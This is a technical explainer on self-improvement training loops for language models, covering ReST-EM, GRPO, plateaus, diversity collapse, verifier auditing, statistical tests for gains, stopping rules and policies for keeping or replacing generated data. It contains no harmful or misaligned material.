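# Techniques for sustaining gains across many rounds of AI self-improvement

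## How a self-improvement loop works and why its gains shrink

A self-improvement loop is a training procedure in which a language model produces its own training data. The model attempts a set of problems, an automatic check discards the failed attempts, and training on the rest makes the model more likely to succeed. The improved model then attempts the problems again. Researchers use such loops mostly for mathematics, programming and formal proof, where a machine can check answers easily. People have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but few worked solutions. Most of the gain usually comes in the first few rounds.

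A round, also called an "iteration", is one pass of generating, checking and training. The verifier is whatever determines which outputs are good enough to train on. It can be an answer key, a set of unit tests, a proof checker, a trained reward model or the model itself.

### One round, step by step

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, describe a typical loop for medical exam questions. They begin with 1,000 questions that come with worked reasoning and roughly 8,300 that come with only the correct answer. Fine-tuning on the smaller set gives a starting model. Each round then runs as follows:

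1. The current model writes ten solutions to every question in the larger set.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and keeps the solutions that match.
3. The accepted solutions join the 1,000 worked examples.
4. Fine-tuning the original base model on the combined set produces the model for the next round.

A model can learn from text it wrote itself because selecting which solutions to train on adds new information. The answer key determines whether each solution is accepted, and training then favours whatever the accepted solutions have in common.

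Steps 1 and 2 are an example of amplification, which means using extra computation to get better outputs than the model gives in one try. Step 4 is distillation, which means training the model to produce the amplified outputs directly. Repeated sampling with a filter is the easiest form of amplification to build, but there are others. Expert Iteration, a method from 2017, used tree search to find better outputs than the model's first choice, then trained the model to imitate them.

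### Pass@k, temperature and entropy in one example

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a problem: 42, which is right, with probability 0.2; 40, with probability 0.7; and 36, with probability 0.1. Its pass@1, the chance that a single sample is right, is 20%. Its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples is right, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Benchmarks average these figures over many problems.

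Sampling temperature changes these odds. Software divides the model's raw score for each option by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the leading option and a high one evens things out. Entropy measures how spread out the resulting probabilities are. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Treating each answer as a single token, the example works out like this:

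| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 54% | 0.51 bits |
| 1 | 20% | 89% | 1.16 bits |
| 2 | 28% | 96% | 1.47 bits |

A higher temperature raises pass@1 here only because the model's most probable answer is wrong, and it would lower pass@1 on a problem where that answer is right. Many papers score models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Scored that way, this model would answer 40 every time and get zero.

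A model that answers a question correctly in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of answering it correctly at least once in ten independent attempts. The self-improvement loop depends on this gap. In 32 attempts, the model will find the right answer about six times, and training on those six shifts probability from the wrong answer, 40, to the right answer, 42.

### ReST-EM, round by round

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe ReST-EM, the loop most often used as a comparison in later work. They applied it to PaLM 2, then Google's main family of language models, using 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and 2,342 introductory programming exercises from APPS. They checked the mathematics against an answer key and the code with test cases.

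In each round the model wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem, at temperature 0.7. Easy problems yield many more correct solutions than hard ones, so the team kept at most ten per problem. Training then maximised

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ a sampled solution, $D_i$ the samples of round $i$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model being trained gives to that solution. The reward $r$ is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one. Rejected solutions therefore drop out of the sum, and what remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted ones. Training stopped when the score on held-out validation problems stopped improving, and every round restarted from the original base model.

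"EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting samples and refitting a model to them. The method guarantees that no round lowers a bound on the model's chance of success, but only on the training problems and only if both steps are exact.

On MATH, the test accuracy of PaLM 2-L, the largest model, rose from 41% in round two to 41.9% in round three. On APPS, the first round brought most of the gain, and the second lowered performance on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming test. Accuracy on the training problems, however, kept rising linearly. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, which they noted was worse on APPS, a dataset with about a third as many problems as MATH.

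Three rounds of training did slightly better than one large round. When the team sampled three times as many MATH solutions from the base model and trained on them once, accuracy reached 40.3%, which was 1.6 points lower than with three rounds. Iteration helped, presumably because an improved model finds solutions that the base model rarely reaches. In another test, the same team saw accuracy dip slightly when they went from 2,000 problems to 4,000. They attributed the dip to possible run-to-run variance, which they lacked the resources to measure. Such variance could also explain a gap as small as 1.6 points between single runs.

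Amplification could still improve results after distillation. When PaLM 2-L sampled 64 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, its score rose from 44.02% before the loop to 48.82% after it. The trained model also beat the base model at every value of $k$ in pass@k, usually by the most at $k=1$.

### Online reinforcement learning as a loop with short rounds

ReST-EM freezes the model while it collects a whole round of samples, whereas online reinforcement learning continually updates the model and draws new samples. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes both as one pipeline of sampling and updating. It notes that strict on-policy training collects new data after every gradient step, which reduces a round to one small update.

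*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared long and short rounds on one synthetic counting task with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. All three methods used the same 73 training problems. The online method was GRPO, which samples several solutions to a problem and rewards each relative to the others.

| Training | Times the samples were drawn afresh | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 67.3% |
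| Filter and train, one round | 1 | 66.9% |
| Filter and train, three rounds | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

Going from one round to three closed 3.2 points, or about 30%, of the 10.9-point gap between the single round and GRPO. The rest can't simply be credited to shorter rounds, because GRPO also learned from failed solutions, used a larger learning rate and drew more samples, and Chaudhry did not separate these effects. Running the same model on a different machine could also shift its score by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry points out that *A Minimalist Approach* found filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples at every iteration competitive with GRPO, which fits the view that the two methods are closely related.

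GRPO made the model more reliable but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem subset, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. The base model's score left little room for an increase, so this result does not contradict the pass@k gains of ReST-EM.

### Why each round adds less

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop mathematically. With unlimited samples and perfect training, one round would be enough. The new model would give each accepted answer its old probability divided by the total probability of all accepted answers, and give rejected answers zero. In the example above, the probability of 42 would rise from 0.2 to 0.2/0.2 = 1. Real loops need more rounds because they learn from a limited number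 of accepted samples.

This sets up a feedback effect. A better model gets more of its solutions accepted, more accepted solutions mean more training data, and more data makes the next model better. Leaving out a small correction term, a model with accuracy $x$ has, with high probability, at least this accuracy after the next round:

$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac{A}{\sqrt{x}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the small share of problems on which the model does far worse than its average, and $A$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of problems $n$ grows. With illustrative values of $\gamma=0.05$ and $A=0.1$, a model that starts at 20% accuracy is guaranteed to reach 73% after one round, 83% after two and 84% after three, and the guarantee stays at 84% after that. The feedback runs out because a model that already gets most of its solutions accepted cannot get many more accepted. Using four times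 as many problems per round would raise the final guarantee to about 90%.

The model also needs a minimum starting accuracy. With these values, a model that begins below roughly 1% is not guaranteed to improve, because it has too few successes to learn from. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar for logic puzzles, using a noisy, unsupervised signal instead of an answer key. A model with 1 billion parameters went from 7.8% to 8.4%, while one with 4 billion improved by 31.2% relative to its starting score. The paper puts the accuracy needed for this task at about 30%.

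The formula gives only a lower bound on accuracy. It assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes and a new sample of problems every round. Most real loops reuse the same problems, and many have verifiers that make mistakes, so they can stall for these reasons too.

### Plateau, falling accuracy and shrinking variety

A plateau means that further rounds bring no measurable gain. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) turns this into a rule that a program can apply. It divides each round's improvement by the amount of data added, smooths the result over time to get $\widehat{\mathrm{MR}}_i$, and declares a plateau at round $t$ when every one of the last $w$ values lies below a threshold $\epsilon$:

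$$\max_{t-w<i\le t}\widehat{\mathrm{MR}}_i<\epsilon$$

Requiring several low values in a row keeps one unlucky round from ending the run.

Collapse is worse than a plateau, and it can mean two things, one of which is a fall in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that existing loops often fall short on complex tasks such as their medical questions, and that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can make it worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes a drastic case. In one set of code-training runs, pass@1 rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a genuine correctness check.

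The other event is a loss of variety, in which the model's outputs become nearly uniform. Accuracy can hold steady or improve while this happens, so a pass@1 curve will not reveal it. Suppose training pushes the model in the example to give 40 with probability 0.99 and 42 with probability 0.01. Greedy accuracy is still zero, but pass@10 has dropped from 89% to about 10%, and the next round will have almost nothing to train on. Chen and colleagues distinguish "model collapse", in which a model loses the rare parts of its output distribution, from "diversity collapse", in which a self-play system generates a narrower range of problems for itself.

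Self-improvement loops still usually plateau early. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) write that "per-round gains typically diminish" while every round requires the full resources again, so each further point of improvement takes more resources. They also cite *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* for a plateau below what training with correct labels achieves, even with ample computation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes consistent saturation as the empirical consensus.

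In two recent systems, gains largely stopped after four to six rounds. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which trains a model to write spreadsheet formulas, exact-match accuracy on an unfamiliar data set rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then levelled off, at 68.9% and 69.2%. *UCoder* (2025), a code-writing system, did best after six rounds with 7 billion parameters, five with 14 billion and four with 32 billion. After that, its scores fluctuated but did not decline.

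### What makes a loop stall

A plateau in performance looks much the same whatever its cause. The proposed remedies address five causes, and several can affect a loop at once.

One cause of shrinking gains, and the easiest to measure, is that problems stop providing a training signal. The model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves, and a problem it never solves yields no accepted solutions. GRPO likewise gets no signal from a group of solutions that all receive the same reward. Chaudhry found that, on mixed-difficulty problems, the share of such groups, with eight samples each, grew from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same loss of signal in whole training sets that have become too easy for strong models. A related problem in filter-and-train loops is that easy problems are overrepresented in the accepted data.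 Hard problems made up a third of one of Chaudhry's training sets but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 accepted solutions.

The loop's success reduces the variety of the model's solutions. Each round makes the solutions the model already finds more probable and the alternatives less probable, which leaves the model fewer new approaches to discover in the next round. Yang and colleagues cite work in which retraining on self-generated data improved mathematics and coding scores, while the outputs grew less diverse and the model generalised less well to unfamiliar data.

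A weak verifier lets mistakes into the training data. Even an answer key accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues saw such cases rise substantially in early trials when they showed the model the answer and asked it to write the solution. Self-generated verifiers carry more risk. Yang and colleagues describe experiments that rewarded the model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed suddenly after prolonged training. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) attributes the levelling-off of its own gains to the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the outputs become when the available verifier selects among them.

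Gains also shrink because the loop lacks outside information. A filter can only choose among outputs the model can already produce. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that plain repeated pretraining on self-generated text does not improve language models of realistic size, and that reported gains depend on prompts and filters designed by people. In a related experiment without training, Chen and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own answers ten times. The amount of change per revision fell by 55%, but a single external check at the third revision made the answers change more again. They add that nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

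Repeated fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks makes a model drift from the base model, and each update can overwrite abilities that the tasks do not exercise. ReST-EM restarts from the base model every round to limit this drift. Many reinforcement-learning systems instead penalise the model for diverging from a fixed copy, called the reference model. Such penalties do not always prevent collapse, since the code-training runs whose performance fell almost to zero had constraints of this kind.

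## Finding out why a loop has stalled and when to stop

Different causes of a stall need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, more training on the same problems makes things worse if the verifier is accepting wrong answers. Taking a few extra measurements each round usually helps narrow down the cause.

### A procedure for finding the cause

The measurements worth recording after every round are the training score, pass@1 and pass@k on held-out problems, the solve rate of each training problem, the true accuracy of a sample of accepted outputs, and scores on a few unrelated tasks. The same measurements are worth taking once on the starting model.

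| What the records show | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises, test score stays flat | Too few problems | Repeat the round with several times as many problems |
| Pass@1 rises, pass@k stays flat or falls | Lost variety | Measure how much the correct solutions differ |
| The verifier accepts more outputs, but their audited accuracy stays flat or falls | A fooled verifier | Audit a larger sample with a more reliable check |
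| Solve rates bunch near 0 and 1 | Spent problems, which no longer give a training signal | Retry the unsolved problems with many more attempts |
| Scores on other tasks fall | Drift from the base model | Run the same round from the base model and compare |

The audit should come first, because the training score and the solve rates both depend on the verifier and mean little if it is wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs is enough to catch the worst failures, since its standard error is 4 points when 80% of them are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, describes a run in which the model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose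 and then fell with every reward it tested that was derived from the model's own confidence or agreement. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) A jump in both the reward and the model's distance from the base model is a warning sign that can be seen without an audit. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), both jumped at about the time held-out accuracy collapsed.

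The loop already computes solve rates, so tracking them takes no extra computation. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem. Problems that the model solved seven or eight times grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it, since a model with a 5% chance per attempt fails all eight 66% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested both extremes with task sets on which the starting model scored between 6% and 78%. Test accuracy declined over the rounds when the sets were too easy, and became unstable and sometimes collapsed when they were too hard.

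The run on MATH also shows what too much training on the same problems looks like. After the fifth epoch, training success rose from 69% to 77% while validation accuracy stayed near 72%. The speed of the rise matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on as few as eight problems and measured how many steps the training reward took to first reach 99% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps, gaining 29.7 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8. The Llama models were memorising, and needed at least 512 problems to generalise well. The Qwen models' mathematics scores hardly depended on the number of problems, so it is worth testing whether a larger set helps before paying for one.

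A falling pass@k is good evidence of lost variety, but variety can also fall while pass@k holds steady. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k depends only on the chance of a correct answer, not on how many different solutions lead to it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school arithmetic, once with GRPO and once by fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution out of eight. Both methods gave a pass@32 of about 97%, but the share of distinct three-word sequences among the correct solutions was 15% lower with GRPO, and still 14% lower after the team cut all solutions to the same length. Counting distinct answers instead exaggerates the difference, because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers. B-STaR, a self-training method, monitors variety and verifier quality during the run and adjusts its sampling accordingly.

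Drift is the easiest cause to miss because it shows up only on tasks outside the loop. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) uses the term "hidden regression" for when the target score improves while some other ability falls by more than a tolerance. The tolerance has to be fixed in advance, or any drop could be judged acceptable.

### *Progress or Regress?*

The most direct study of what else changes as pass@1 rises is *Progress or Regress?* by Wu, Li and Liu (2024). They ran loops with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on MATH, CommonsenseQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MBPP (short Python programs). In the first round, they fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In every later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem at temperature 0.75, and the researchers used the answer key to sort them into correct and incorrect.

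The team compared three ways of training on the results. The first fine-tuned on correct answers. The second used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a correct answer over an incorrect one to the same question. The third alternated the two. On GSM8K, pass@1 changed as follows:

| Model | After round one | Best round, fine-tuning | Best round, DPO | Best round, alternating |
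|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |

Scores generally levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. The "best round" is the one with the highest test score, which inflates all of these figures. Some gains on MBPP were as small as 0.6 points on 500 test problems, far too small to distinguish from chance.

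Wu, Li and Liu also proposed using DPO or alternation if more than half of the model's sampled answers are correct after round one, and plain fine-tuning otherwise. Mistral-7B was an exception in their results. Only 14% of its samples on MATH were correct, yet it reached 17.6% with alternation and 15.4% with fine-tuning.

For the Mistral-7B runs, they then collected the test problems that a later model solved and the round-one model did not. With up to 64 attempts, the round-one model solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the loop had mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. The test is weak for CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options, because 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

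Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied under all three methods. The team measured variety by distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning and, for mathematics, distinct equations.

The models trained on GSM8K were also tested outside their training distribution, on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy significantly, as did alternating it with DPO. DPO alone raised accuracy, but mainly on easy problems. The relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three methods.

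Another run used LLaMA-2-70B with alternation for five rounds. Accuracy on GSM8K declined after the fourth round and variety fell again, but accuracy on MATH improved. The authors suspect that larger models generalise better. The damage may also have been limited because the 70B run trained only a small set of added weights, whereas the smaller models had all their weights updated.

Later work also found a plateau and a loss of variety. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), models that judged their own answers stopped improving on MATH within four rounds, and the range of problems a 7B model could solve with many attempts shrank over those rounds.

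Training does not always reduce variety, however. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 models from the Olmo 3 family and found that the same training method affected variety differently depending on the data. In experiments by Rath and colleagues, fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions increased all three of their general measures of variety in every run, though pass@1 fell slightly.

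The conclusion that loops teach almost nothing new has held up less well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of these solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others that it could solve before, so total pass@256 fell. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), staged reinforcement learning took a 4B model from no fully solved problems in 128 attempts to solving a whole family of programming puzzles. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training tends to narrow what a model can solve while prolonged training can widen it, which would reconcile the two sets of findings.

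### Why there can be a best number of rounds

Repeated self-training can help at first and then do harm, even when there is no verifier to exploit. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) prove this for linear regression with more input features than training examples. They fit the first model to noisy labels. In each later round, they draw new inputs, label them with the previous model's predictions and fit a new model to those labels.

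With only $n$ examples, each new model can pick up only part of what the previous one learned. The noise from the original labels is spread over all directions in feature space, so every round removes a good share of it. The real signal lies along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and it fades more slowly. In the simplest case it lies along a single direction with variance $s$, while the inputs have variance 1 in every other direction. Each fit then keeps a fraction $\kappa=s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal, with $\tau=p/n-1$. After $t$ rounds of self-training, which make $t+1$ fits in all, the error is $B_t+V_t$, where

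$$B_t=s\,r^2\,(1-\kappa^{t+1})^2,\qquad V_t=\frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,\kappa^{2t+2}+\frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau}$$

Here $B_t$ is the error from lost signal, $V_t$ is the error from noise, and $r^2$ is the strength of the signal. The noise term starts at $V_0=\sigma^2/\tau+\tau r^2\kappa^2/s$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. With illustrative values of $s=25$, $\tau=1$, $r^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, the formulas give:

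| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Three rounds are best here. With a quarter of the label noise ($\sigma^2=1$), two rounds would be best because there is less noise to remove. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the signal would fade as fast as the noise, and the U-shaped curve would disappear.

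ResNet-50, an image classifier, showed the same U-shape when trained on CIFAR-10 with moderately noisy labels. With heavier noise, the improvement lasted longer. The paper also derives a way to estimate the best stopping point from the original training data alone, by adjusting the model's measured error on that data to account for its having already seen the data.

That estimate relies on the linear model, so it does not carry over directly to language models. The theory also does not include a verifier, which adds information in every round and could delay or remove the turning point. The theory still shows that an early gain does not guarantee that the next round will help.

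### Telling a gain from noise

Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 test problems correctly, with one attempt at each. The standard error of that score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{500}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. If the next round's model scores 61% on another 500 problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.1 points. A one-point gain is about a third of that and can't be told from noise.

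Testing both models on the same problems helps, because they tend to find the same ones easy or hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practicable. If the two models' results have correlation $\rho$ and about the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is $\mathrm{SE}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$:

| Correlation between the models' results | Standard error of the difference | Gain needed for significance at the 5% level |
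|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate problem sets) | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.9 | 1.0 point | 1.9 points |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as a single model's, as in the middle row. At that level, even a paired test would need roughly 9,200 problems for a one-point gain to reach significance.

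Sampling several answers per problem is often an easier way to reduce noise in test results than finding more problems. Some of the noise comes from which problems are in the test, and some from the randomness of the model's answers. Averaging reduces the noise from randomness, which Wang found is typically the larger part. In one comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

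Testing several rounds together also helps. If five rounds each add one point, no single round's gain is distinguishable from noise, but the combined five-point gain is about 2.3 times the standard error in the middle row.

These calculations leave out other sources of error, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of an AI judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. As a simple check, it also runs the whole comparison on two sets of samples from the same model, where any difference is a fault in the measurement.

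### Controls for a claim of sustained gain

Five rounds use about five times as much sampling and training as one, so the fair comparison is a single round with the same total computation, like the single-round control for ReST-EM. Without that comparison, the gain may be due entirely to the extra samples rather than to repetition.

The whole loop needs repeating from the start with different random seeds, because a chance event in an early round affects every later round. Lin tested CARE, a system that decides between stretches of training which checkpoint to keep and how long to train next. Over three runs of a 7B model, CARE appeared to beat plain training by 14 points. After two more runs, the advantage fell to about 2 points, because most of the original gap had come from one lucky run.

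The final score should come from a third set of problems, used for neither training nor checkpoint selection. If five checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 2.2 points, the one with the highest score would look about 2.5 points better than it was. This bias is smaller when all five are scored on the same problems, but it always makes the loop's gains look larger than they are.

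Every comparison should also include the starting model. On hard MATH-500 problems, Rath and colleagues found that GRPO beat fine-tuning on pass@1, but neither improved on the starting model. Fine-tuning lost about 3 points, and GRPO showed no significant change.

### A stopping rule

Stopping early can preserve variety in a model's answers, but it can also lower pass@1. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that stopping one method after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath, a test of scientific and mathematical problems, from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. A model that will generate more training data needs the variety, while one that is about to go into use may need the higher pass@1.

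With online reinforcement learning, checking only at the end of a round can be too late. In one of Lin's runs on programming tasks, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Training for 20 more steps from the step-50 checkpoint gave a pass@1 of 81%, while doing the same from the collapsed step-150 checkpoint gave zero.

Lin therefore tested a rule that carries the best checkpoint forward and limits the next stretch of training to three more steps than that checkpoint needed. After ten stretches, a 7B model averaged 22.2% over three runs with the rule and 11.8% over five runs without it. The confidence intervals overlap, and each stretch had only 30 held-out problems, so the choice of best checkpoint was partly luck. When Lin combined the rule with GRPO, a collapse in the last stretch of one run pulled the average below that of GRPO alone.

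A rule that allows for noise, and for the failures described above, could run as follows:

1. Before the first round, set aside a validation set and a final test set. Decide the smallest gain over three rounds that would justify their cost, and the largest acceptable drop on other tasks.
2. Save every checkpoint. In online reinforcement learning, run a quick validation check several times within each round.
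3. After each round, compare the current model with the one from three rounds earlier on the same validation problems, using several answers per problem. Call the gain $g$ and its standard error $e$.
4. If $g+2e$ is below the smallest worthwhile gain, treat the loop as having reached a plateau. If not, and $g$ is above $2e$, continue. In any other case the result is unclear, so collect more answers or add problems. For a long run, a curve fitted to the scores can also help to forecast how much improvement is left.
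5. Stop immediately and return to the last good checkpoint if validation accuracy or audited accuracy falls by more than two standard errors, or if another task falls by more than the agreed limit. Repair a fooled verifier before resuming. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) notes that early stopping avoids this kind of collapse but leaves the weakness in place.
6. At a plateau, use the table of symptoms to choose one remedy and run three more rounds. If the gain is still too small, stop, pick the checkpoint with the best validation score and run it once on the final test set.

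## Keeping the data from earlier rounds

Each round produces a set of accepted outputs, which the next round can train on again or discard. Keeping them requires little beyond storage and mainly helps limit drift and loss of variety. Most of the theory comes from research on a different problem, where AI-generated text fills the web and later models train on it. Those studies use no verifier, so they show the effects of repeated training on model outputs alone.

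### Replace, accumulate and replace-multiple

Suppose round one trains a model on $T$ original examples, and each later round trains a new model. There are three main policies for the data:

| Policy | Training data in round $n$ | Share of original data in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | $T$ examples from the latest model | 0% |
| Replace-multiple | $nT$ examples from the latest model | 0% |
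| Accumulate | The $T$ original examples plus $T$ from each earlier model | 10% |

Replace-multiple is useful mostly as a control. It gives each round as much data as accumulation does, but with none kept from earlier rounds. It also requires more generated text, with ten rounds taking 54 batches instead of nine.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the policies by pretraining small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round they trained a freshly initialised model for one pass, then had it generate as much text as the original collection contained. They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss on held-out original stories, which is lower when the model assigns those stories a higher probability.

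| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace-multiple | Round 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 |

By round ten, the small GPT-2 model's loss under replacement had reached 2.91, or 9.85 at the lower temperature. At a loss of 1.82, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 16%, and at 2.91, about 5%. Replace-multiple did better than plain replacement but still got worse, so the quantity of data explains only part of the difference.

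Longer training, rather than self-improvement, probably explains most of the fall in loss under accumulation. Each round had more data than the last, so it took more training steps. On a fifth of the data, four rounds of accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while three passes over the original stories, with no synthetic text, lowered it to 1.99.

Two other kinds of model gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight rounds, its test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, the loss jumped in the first round that used synthetic data and changed little afterwards.

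The team also trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, on 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the model eventually generated the same face every time. Accumulation worked much better, but the test error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The final model could still reconstruct glasses from a photograph that contained them, so it had kept the ability but rarely used it when generating new faces. The same problem could go unnoticed in a self-improvement loop, since the loop trains only on what the model generates.

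### Why accumulation limits the error

Linear regression shows why old data help. Let the true relationship be $y=x\cdot w^*+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and $x$ has $d$ independent features of variance 1. Ordinary least squares on $T$ examples gives an estimate $\hat w_1$ with expected squared error

$$c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

Each later round labels the same $T$ inputs with the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise. Let $e_n$ be the shift that round $n$'s noise causes in the estimate. The shifts are independent, and each has expected squared size $c$.

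Under replacement, the new model learns the old model's weights plus the new shift:

$$\hat w_n=\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$$

The squared errors add up, so the error after $n$ rounds is $cn$.

Under accumulation, the pool in round $n$ contains $n$ batches with identical inputs, so fitting the whole pool gives the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first $n-1$ batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, because that is how the loop obtained the previous model. The newest batch alone would give $\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$. Therefore

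$$\hat w_n=\frac{(n-1)\hat w_{n-1}+\hat w_{n-1}+e_n}{n}=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

Dividing a shift by $n$ divides its squared size by $n^2$, so the total error is

$$c\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\approx1.645\,c$$

Replace-multiple averages $n$ fresh batches, which divides the squared shift by $n$ instead of $n^2$. The error is then $c(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n)$, which grows slowly but without limit.

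With $\sigma^2=1$, $d=10$ and $T=111$, the starting error $c$ is 0.1, and the three policies give:

| Round | Replace | Replace-multiple | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.228 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |

Accumulation keeps the error between 0.1 and 0.164. This limits the damage, but the first model remains the best one. The next section covers a proof that accumulation alone cannot beat it.

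Accumulation also protects variety. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, studied a loop that repeatedly fits a bell curve to data and samples from it. Under replacement, the variance shrinks to zero. Under accumulation with $m$ samples per round, the expected variance settles at this fraction of its original value:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt m)}{\pi/\sqrt m}$$

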